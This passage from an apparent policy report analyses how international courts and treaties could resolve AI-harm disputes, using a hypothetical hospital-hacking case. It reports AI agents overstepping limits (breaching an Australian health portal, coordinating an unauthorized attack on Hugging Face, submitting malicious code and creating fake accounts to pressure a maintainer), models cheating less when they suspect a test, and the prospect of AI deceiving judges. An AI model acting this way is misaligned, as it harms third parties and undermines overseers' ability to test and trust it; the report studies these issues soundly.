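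Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue, but only within their own territory. Businesses can also agree to private arbitration. JAMS, an American arbitration company, issued rules for AI disputes in 2024 that let an expert inspect a system under secure conditions, so its owner doesn't have to hand it to the other side. Both sides must agree to use the rules, so they are more useful for contract disputes than for claims by strangers the system has injured.

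A government that blames another government for AI harm can go to the World Court only if both accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally, so the two leading AI powers could usually refuse. The complaining government would also have to show that the other had broken a rule of international law. One possible rule comes from the Corfu Channel case, in which the judges held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. No international court has decided whether that rule covers a private company's AI model.

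### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it creates no court. Under article 29, governments that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, such as seeking help from the conference of the treaty's members.

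People whose rights an AI system has violated have to rely on national law. Article 14 requires each government to provide effective remedies, including enough information for people to contest a decision and a way to complain to the authorities. Governments can apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or deal with private AI in some other way. The EU filed a declaration on this point when it ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

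The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 by the Council of Europe's count. The treaty takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It does not appear to be in force yet. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the EU's ratification but gives no date on which the treaty takes effect for the EU.

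### Courts for states

The weakest proposal for disputes between states resembles the Council of Europe's clause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article XII requires governments in a dispute to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice" under article 33 of the UN Charter. The Charter's list includes arbitration and courts, but a government accused of breaking the cap could keep negotiating indefinitely.

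Under Miotti's draft, governments would report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The draft leaves creating an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Until those negotiations succeeded, nobody could make a binding finding that a country had exceeded the cap.

A more ambitious plan comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a broad treaty with more specific agreements, called protocols, added to it. One protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers according to the risk they pose to the whole world:

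- Systems with negligible risk would need no global restrictions.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence.
- Systems with tolerable risk could be developed and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Systems with unacceptable risk would be illegal until developers could make them safer.

The protocol would set up an "Adjudicator" alongside a political council, a scientific commission, a regulatory agency and the laboratory. The Adjudicator would hear disputes between member states, applying existing international law and new rules from the council. It would report its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties.

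This gives the Adjudicator less power than its name suggests. The council, a political body, would decide on enforcement and write some of the law that the Adjudicator applied. The proposal does not specify the number of judges, how they would be chosen, or whether the council could reject a finding. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary and allow for existing institutions to take on these roles, so the World Court could conceivably be the Adjudicator.

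Other plans borrow from the World Trade Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, came out of a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It recommends drawing on the WTO for ideas about "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms" and credits the WTO with binding arbitration and efficient, orderly trade. The passage doesn't mention that the WTO had lost its appeal judges, or that governments had by then been filing appeals that no one could hear for almost six years.

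In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a postdoctoral researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, describes how it could work. Governments would run it under a treaty, and it would set safety standards, monitor compliance and resolve disputes over civilian AI. Huang would also give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice on an advisory council. The post doesn't explain who would judge disputes or what would happen to the losing party.

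The United Nations has created bodies to study and discuss AI, but none to judge AI harms. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others talk. Neither can rule against a government or compensate a victim. No proposal for a UN court on AI appears to have come before the Assembly in 2026.

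### Bodies that hear injured people

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also let the Adjudicator take cases from countries that lack adequate laws, for example on liability. This may be their most useful idea for individuals, because a person injured in a country with no workable liability law could have their case heard even if the company responsible was based elsewhere. But the proposal describes this role in a single line, without specifying whether victims could file cases themselves or would need their government to do it, or who would decide that a country's laws were inadequate.

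Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, describe in more detail how such cases might move between national and international bodies. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference or harm. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose an international convention listing the rights that civilian AI systems must respect, which national or EU courts would enforce against companies. They suggest specialized courts, such as a new European one, because judges would need considerable expertise.

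A case would move to the international level only if a government seemed to be violating the convention or failing to enforce it. A specialized agency with its own monitoring and adjudication body could then decide whether an AI system had violated rights, or whether a government had done too little to prevent the violation. The agency could have several levels of commissions, with lower ones asking a higher one for guidance on new questions, much as national courts in the EU consult the EU's Court of Justice. Local bodies would keep some freedom to reflect local values.

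Developers would also use the rulings to train AI systems to predict how the adjudicators would judge a plan and to drop any plan they would probably condemn. A few cases could then affect a very large number of decisions that never reached a judge.

Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that this gives a capable AI system a reason to deceive or manipulate the judges. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the commissions their own AI tools and letting them revise a judgment later, when the consequences are clearer and the tools are better. Caroline Foster proposed similar revision by international courts when the science changes after a ruling, but only in exceptional cases. If revision were regular, a company that won could never be sure that the ruling would stand.

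*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) outlines a worldwide compensation scheme based on strict liability and a pooled fund. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that an AI system caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Many contributors would pay into the fund, so a victim's compensation wouldn't depend on one company being solvent.

International law already has a compensation fund for oil spills. A shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit, and a fund paid for by companies that receive oil covers much of the rest. A similar fund for AI harms could spare victims from having to prove that someone was careless, though they would still have to prove what caused the harm. According to the paper, rivalry between states makes such collective arrangements hard to reach.

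An article in Lawfare instead proposes that AI companies build internal courts to decide how their models should interpret ambiguous rules. Each ruling would set a precedent for later ones. These courts might make models more predictable, but they would mainly help companies govern their own products rather than give injured outsiders a place to seek damages.

### Technical bodies that decide breaches

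The most detailed draft gives the decision to governments, with technical staff to find the facts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that might lead to superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, had taken about four times the 10^24 limit.

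The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could add more members. A Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips, monitor large data centres and classify research as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could ask it to clarify these categories, but the article on restricted research gives them no right of appeal.

Article XI sets out what happens when one government suspects another:

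1. The complaining government notifies the other, the director-general and the council.
2. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
3. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining government can ask the council to adjudicate, and can request an inspection.
4. The council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
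5. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They cut the limit to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. The limit applies only to the exchange of letters, and the council has no deadline for its ruling. The Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages governments to take suitable disputes to the World Court, but article XI omits this provision.

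A country that requests a surprise inspection, called a challenge inspection, needs "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the consensus of the council. The accused country must then grant access within 24 hours. Both countries must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

Under the consensus rule, either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. A finding of violation against either might be just as hard to get, because a majority of two members requires both votes, unless the accused country were barred from voting. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting each run its own verification. Each could then reach its own conclusion, but it would be a rival's intelligence assessment rather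 than a judgment.

Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government could take them against any country or group, including countries outside the agreement, if it had credible evidence of an imminent or ongoing attempt to build superintelligence. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and other measures such as sanctions should normally come first. The government would publish its reasons, and the council would review the action.

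Scher and colleagues hope that article XI is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they strike, but admit that no agreement can stop a government that thinks its security is at risk, so the review after a strike is an important part of the proposal. A target country that belonged to the agreement could also file a complaint about misuse, but a finding in its favour would not undo the destruction of a data centre.

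Some proposals would have a technical body act before harm occurs. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* calls for an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the United Nations that would help decide whether AI products may go on the market. The agency would resemble a drug regulator more than a court, since a company would have to satisfy it before anyone had a complaint.

### Prosecuting individuals

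All these proposals target governments, companies or products rather than individuals. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) considers what a treaty on extreme AI risk could learn from the International Criminal Court. It does not present the court as best practice or a neat fit for AI, and notes that discussion of enforcement has barely begun. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility that governments might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. Nobody seems to have drafted such an offence, and the Rome Statute would need an amendment or a very broad reading to cover it.

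### The case for existing courts

One argument for using existing courts is that states already have a legal duty to control AI, so a case would not require a new treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They argue that, combined with the right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is.

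Human rights judges have already accepted a similar argument about climate change. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case brought by an association of older women, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about warming. The judges relied on the scientific consensus about warming, as the law of the sea tribunal did a month later. There is no comparable consensus about AI. Some researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, and others don't take it seriously.

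In the same case, the judges accepted the association's claim but rejected those of four individual women, who had not shown that warming affected them seriously enough. That day they also rejected a case that young people in Portugal had brought against more than 30 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. Someone in Lisbon harmed by an American or Chinese model would face the same obstacle, and neither the United States nor China is a member of the court.

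In practice, the UN's human rights bodies reach only a little further. The United States has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the treaty's committee, and China hasn't ratified the treaty at all. These bodies hear complaints against governments, so someone harmed by a company's product has to argue that a government should have prevented the harm. For this reason, Bajgar and Horenovsky want more emphasis on developers' duties.

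Those who would rely on national courts first argue that international enforcement is weak and that even an international system would ultimately depend on national courts. They also argue that a strong new body could alarm governments that want to protect their sovereignty, or take on policy questions that belong to legislatures. Starting with the rights that nearly every country already protects, often through criminal law, would reduce these risks, though it would leave out harms such as financial instability.

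Huang takes the opposite view, arguing that questions about discrimination by algorithms or the reasons for an automated decision require technical knowledge that general international bodies cannot easily supply, and that fragmented national rules let developers move to the jurisdiction with the weakest regulation. The point about fragmentation is convincing, but the one about knowledge is weaker because a general court can appoint experts, even if most have been slow to do so.

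These positions can be combined because they suit different cases. Claims by people harmed by a chatbot naturally belong in national courts, and human rights courts can deal with a government that ignored the problem. Neither can quickly establish whether a foreign government is secretly training a banned model. The argument for a new body is strongest in that case, but it supports creating an inspectorate rather than another court.

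### Rules on evidence and experts

| Proposal | Who could complain about whom | Who decides | Main evidence | Time limit | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | State about state; individuals under national law | The states themselves; national authorities | Not specified | None | None at international level |
| Miotti | State about state | The states, by a method they agree on | States' own reports on their AI hardware | None | None specified |
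| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | State about state; also cases from countries without adequate laws | The Adjudicator makes findings and the council acts on them | Not specified | None | Remedies or penalties, as recommendations |
| Bajgar and Horenovsky | People against companies in national courts; states before an agency | National or specialized courts; the agency's adjudicators | Not specified in courts; the agency's own monitoring | None | National penalties |
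| Scher and colleagues | State about state | The Executive Council | Chip monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain, none for the ruling | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, Protective Actions |

Only Scher and colleagues explain in any detail where the facts would come from. They propose using inspections, satellite images and whistleblowers. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind anyone who reported a violation. Governments could also share intelligence with the technical body in confidence.

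It is much less clear how the accused government could answer that evidence. Article XI does not settle whether it could attend the closed technical sessions, see the intelligence against it or bring its own experts. If it could do none of these things, the technical staff would resemble informal experts, whose advice the parties never hear. Article XI also gives the council no standard of proof for finding a violation and does not say who bears the burden of proof. The nearest thing to a standard, "credible evidence", applies instead to the decision to act against a suspected project.

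Cass-Beggs and colleagues place the experts in the scientific commission, which would assess the risk of different AI systems and advise the council and the agency. They don't list the Adjudicator among the bodies it would advise, so the Adjudicator might have to judge a dispute over a system's risk tier without its own source of scientific advice. They also propose that, under uncertainty, regulators work from the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range. If the Adjudicator did the same, a government accused of allowing an unacceptable system could lose even if most experts thought the system was safe.

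Bajgar and Horenovsky want judges with specialist knowledge, but their proposal has no rules for choosing or questioning experts. Huang proposes standing committees of AI safety specialists, whose findings would "carry enforcement weight" because a binding treaty would back them. That could make the committees the real judges, and the post doesn't explain how a government could challenge them. JAMS has the most practical rule for letting an expert examine a valuable model without giving its secrets to the other side, a problem any of these bodies would face.

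## Which lessons carry over to AI disputes?

No international court has yet decided a case about AI harm, so this section tests the older forums' lessons on an invented one.

Suppose a company in a country called Tovaria runs one of its AI models as an agent, a program that uses computers and websites by itself to complete a task. While researching the price of medicines, the agent breaks into the network that links the public hospitals of another country, Marania, and tampers with files there. For nine days doctors can't see patients' medication records, and emergency departments turn ambulances away. Marania's government puts the cost at US$400 million and believes that some patients died because of the delays. Tovaria's government replies that the company is a private business and that criminals probably did the damage.

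The break-in is realistic. Hindustan Times' *First-ever known AI hack of govt system* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal while the company's researchers were using an internal model to study public spending on medicines. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, believed it had not touched personal information. OpenAI said the agent might also have tried to get into other Australian government sites (Digi.no's *Open AI-agent hacket helsevesenet i Australia* (2026)).

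A lesson below is *well supported* if several cases in more than one forum back it, *suggestive* if the evidence is one or two cases or is indirect, and *speculative* if it rests mostly on reasoning.

### Which court could hear the case?

Marania first needs a court whose authority Tovaria has accepted. If the two countries have not both accepted the World Court's jurisdiction, Marania needs Tovaria's consent after the event or a treaty that sends disputes to judges. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, has such a clause, but governments can opt out of it. The convention's duties also mostly concern criminal law and police cooperation.

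Marania would then have to connect the company's conduct to Tovaria. International law does not normally treat a private company's acts as its government's, so Marania would argue that Tovaria knew, or should have known, about the danger and did too little. The closest precedent is the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington state. In 1941 the arbitrators held that a state must not allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". However, the arbitrators could hear that case because Canada had agreed to arbitration by treaty, which Tovaria has not done.

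One well-supported lesson is that governments should accept jurisdiction before a dispute arises. The law of the sea cases against Russia and China went ahead without their participation because both had joined the convention years earlier. A more tentative lesson is that companies should be able to appear as parties, as they can in investment arbitration and in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Tovaria's company has the records and the money, and it would be odd to decide the case without it.

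Governments would also have to stop a single member from emptying the court by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. If they fail to fill a seat within six months, for example, an outside official could fill it. The law of the sea convention works this way when a state refuses to help form an arbitral tribunal. *Governing dual-use technologies*, by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), describes the same weakness in the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, which decides by consensus. Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

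The case against this protection is that powerful countries may refuse to join without a veto. China also cited the appointment of arbitrators by an outside official as a reason to reject the South China Sea award. A compromise is to give the leading AI countries guaranteed seats, but no veto, on the body that chooses the judges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The need for some protection is well supported, but it is uncertain whether the United States or China would accept it.

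### The first six weeks

Marania would probably first ask for an interim order. The law of the sea tribunal usually rules on such requests in one to two months. Marania could ask Tovaria to make the company keep its agents off Marania's networks and to preserve every record of what happened in March.

Governments have tended to obey interim orders that placed little burden on them, such as releasing a ship. Marania should therefore ask for narrow measures like preserving records. Shutting down a popular model everywhere would harm customers who had nothing to do with the hospitals and give Tovaria a strong reason to refuse.

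AI makes the timing harder because victims may not know they have been harmed. Albanese did not announce the June breach until late September, and *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he complained OpenAI took too long to reveal it. The Australian government may have been slow too, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays there. A court that rules in six weeks can't help much with evidence that disappeared in the three months before anyone asked for it.

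The objection to fast orders is that judges would act on untested evidence, and a rival government could use them to harass a successful company. Judges could limit this by requiring the claimant to post security for the loss if the order proves unjustified, as the Netherlands had to do to free the *Arctic Sunrise*. The evidence that courts can issue orders in weeks is strong. The evidence that such orders would restrain a company through its government is only suggestive, because states have complied with about half of the World Court's interim orders.

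### Logs and weights that a company holds

Marania has its own network records, which might show when the intruder arrived and from which addresses. The company has nearly everything else, including the logs of the agent's actions, the instructions it received, any warnings from monitoring software, and the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Tovaria's government may have none of these.

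Two investigations in 2026 show how much investigators depend on a company's goodwill. In one, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation during a test of hacking ability, but they used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization, carried out the investigation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* (Reed, 2026) reports that they spent six days on it and that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

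The reviewers had far better access than most arbitrators get. But the experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the review concentrated on a single week. It left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The other investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic could also decline METR's requests. The worry about competitors is reasonable, but a company defending itself against a US$400 million claim, as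 neither of these companies was, would have more reason to withhold information.

Some legal tools for preserving and obtaining evidence already exist. Members of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, can ask each other to preserve computer data for at least 60 days, but only for criminal investigations. American federal courts can order people and companies in the United States to produce evidence for a foreign or international tribunal. In 2022 the Supreme Court limited this power to tribunals with governmental authority, which would probably include a court that countries created by treaty.

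A treaty on AI harm should go further and require a company that learns of a serious incident to tell the affected government, keep the logs, and store an exact copy of the model and the software around it. Three years of storage would not be enough, since many cases last longer. The tribunal's expert could inspect the material on the company's premises, much as under the JAMS rules.

There are good objections to a duty to preserve evidence. Logs may contain customers' private conversations, and a stored copy of a dangerous model could be stolen. Wasil and colleagues point out that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. A company might also record less, so a duty to preserve logs would need a duty to create them. The WTO's tobacco packaging case, in which parties handed over raw data, suggests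 that confidentiality procedures can work, but those data were much less sensitive than a frontier model.

### What if the records never arrive?

Judges can already draw an adverse inference against a government that withholds evidence, but they seldom do. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce its naval orders, and the World Court drew no adverse inference. The court also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled its own coast. Marania could ask to do the same, since it can't search a data centre in Tovaria.

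A clearer rule would make the inference automatic. If the tribunal ordered a specific record and a government or a company under its control failed, without a good reason, to produce it, the judges would presume that the record supports the other side on that point. Tovaria could rebut the presumption with other evidence.

The strongest objection to this presumption is that it might make Tovaria liable for something criminals did, just because a company lost a file. Claimants would also have an incentive to demand records they expected a government to withhold for national security reasons. The presumption should therefore apply only after the claimant has produced independent evidence, such as Marania's network records. Good evidence shows that judges make little use of inferences they are free not to draw, but the case for an automatic inference is speculative because none of the four forums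 has tried one.

### Did the model do it, and why?

Marania has to show that this agent entered the network and that the intrusion, rather than some fault in the hospitals' own systems, caused the nine days of disruption. Investigators can address both questions by checking several kinds of record against one another, much as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor did with phone and payment records in the Bemba bribery case. Network addresses alone would prove little because hackers can disguise them.

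An obvious way to find out why an agent acted as it did is to put the same model in a copy of the same situation and watch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after a security incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as an exercise, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

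*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated re-runs, in which the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A company's defence that its agent "thought it was a test" should therefore carry little weight. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

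#### A model that behaves better when watched

Re-running an incident in the laboratory works only if the model behaves there as it did outside. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of this using a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When one added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

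If the effect is real, it could badly mislead a court. Suppose the judges' expert runs a model 20 times. If the model misbehaves in 34 per cent of runs, the expert will almost certainly see it happen at least once. If it misbehaves in 7 per cent, there is nearly a one in four chance that the expert will see nothing wrong.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts, signals inside the model linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes behaviour, which a judge would need.

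#### A model that no longer exists

Polluted soil stays where it is, so the Perenco arbitrators could send an expert years later. But Tovaria's company could update or withdraw its model the day after the attack. If the agent ran on an internal model, as in Australia, outsiders may never have had access to it. An expert who tested an updated version would be testing a different model from the one in dispute. This is the main reason to require an exact stored copy of the version used in the attack.

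Even good access might not settle why a model acted as it did. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

The judges may not have to decide what the agent believed. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, argue that talk of models going rogue shifts responsibility from a company to its product, and that the hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures. Whether or not they are right about the technology, their argument is useful to Marania's case. Marania needs to prove that the company let an agent operate on the internet without adequate limits and that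 Tovaria failed to supervise the company, neither of which depends on what the agent believed.

#### Finding the facts together

Before the hearing, the judges could order Marania, Tovaria and the company to investigate together. Each government would name two experts, the tribunal would name a fifth, and the group would agree on the tests before anyone ran them. The experts would report within six months. The Malaysia–Singapore order on land reclamation worked much like this, and the Ecuador pollution cases show the problems that arise when rival consultants choose their own samples.

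But Malaysia and Singapore wanted to settle. Tovaria could name obstructive experts or delay access to the model. A group that has to agree may also write a vague report. The order should let the tribunal's expert finish the work alone if one side stalls. This lesson is tentative because it depends largely on one success.

### Experts who depend on the developers

Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Others hold shares in those companies or depend on them for research money or access. Even the careful inquiry into Mythos 5 had conflicts of interest on both sides, because Anthropic had built the model and AISI had run the exercise with the internet switched on. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needed OpenAI's permission to do the work. An evaluator that expects to need such permission again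 has some reason to soften its criticism.

The WTO's test of "justifiable doubts" is a reasonable starting point. It would exclude anyone who helped build or assess the model in dispute, whose conflict would be like the one in the hormones case. Excluding everyone who ever worked for a developer would probably leave too few qualified people. Judges could instead require experts to disclose shares, grants, free computing time and job offers, and appoint three experts for each important question. A researcher from a rival company would need the same scrutiny as one from the defendant.

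A standing list of vetted experts would let a court do most of this before a case arrives. A shortlist helped the International Criminal Court appoint Duterte's medical panel in weeks, while the Perenco arbitrators took months to find their expert. But a list can go unused, as the law of the sea lists apparently have, and being on one is little evidence of an expert's quality. AI also changes quickly, so someone who knew the best models in 2027 may know little about those of 2030. Governments might also nominate loyal officials. Reviewing the list every year and letting the court appoint people who are not on it would help with both problems. A list can probably save months, but there is no evidence that it leads to better judgments.

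### How far AI moves while judges deliberate

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that time horizons on mainly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow about tenfold in a year.

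| Length of proceedings | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week urgent order (about 1.5 months) | 0.4 | 1.3 times | 36 hours |
| 18-month case | 18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 | 2^5 = 32 times | 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work |
| 36-month case | 36 ÷ 3.6 = 10 | 2^10 = 1,024 times | about 27,600 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work |

Three years is close to the normal length of a full case at the law of the sea tribunal. The figures are sensitive to small errors in the doubling time, because each doubling builds on the last. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Even so, a 10 per cent error either way turns the 1,024 into anything from about 550 to about 2,200. The horizons themselves are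 less certain, and one kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A time horizon 1,024 times as long does not make a model 1,024 times as capable or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

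Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that such extrapolations describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, so the 36-month figure could also be too low.

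None of this matters much for Marania's compensation claim, because what the agent did in March stays the same however good its successors become, and Marania can still be paid for the damage after a late judgment. Speed matters for orders about the future. If the judges tell the company to install a particular filter on a particular model, the order will probably be obsolete when it arrives. They would do better to specify a result, such as keeping the company's agents out of Marania's hospital systems, and have an expert check compliance every few months. Numerical limits also become outdated. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable over time, so they allow for changes to their limits. The lesson that interim orders matter more as AI speeds up is suggestive, because it combines a measured trend with a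 guess about how long the trend will last.

### Paying the hospitals

Marania should be able to document the cost of repairs and cancelled operations. The deaths are harder to attribute, since some of the patients would have died anyway. A statistician could estimate how many more died in those nine days than in a normal period, but only as a range. If the judges award a sum based on that range, they should explain how they chose it, which the World Court did not do when it valued deaths and injuries in the Congo case.

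Collecting from an AI company may be easier than collecting from a state. Unlike Spain, a company has no state immunity, and it may have offices, data centres and paying customers in many countries. A treaty that made every member enforce an award against the company, as the ICSID Convention does for investment awards, could therefore work quite well even if Tovaria's government did nothing. This argument is only suggestive, because it applies a rule that works in most investment cases to a different kind of debtor.

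Governments could also require developers to deposit money or carry insurance as a condition of operating in member countries, and any unpaid award would automatically come out of it. The best evidence that this can work comes from the European Union. In 2021 its Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day over a disputed system for disciplining judges. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

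The Commission already held money due to Poland, though, and no AI body would hold money due to the United States or China. Small developers might struggle to afford the deposit, and an automatic payment is hard to reverse if a court later annuls the award. The payment could also become a fee for continuing the harm, as American tariffs in effect did in the hormones dispute. The evidence that penalties work when somebody already holds the money is suggestive, and extending the idea to AI companies is speculative.

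### When a court is the wrong tool

Sceptics have a strong case, because much of what Marania needed was a check on the agent before March. A court normally hears about a danger only after a dispute has started, while an inspection agency can visit regularly. Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements and concluded that strong verification was vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors later exposed.

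Inspectors also miss things and, like judges, need a government's consent. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found violations. The IAEA can't punish anyone and has to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Inspectors are still better suited than courts to dealing with secret training of banned models, but to protect the hospitals they would have to notice one badly supervised agent among a very large number.

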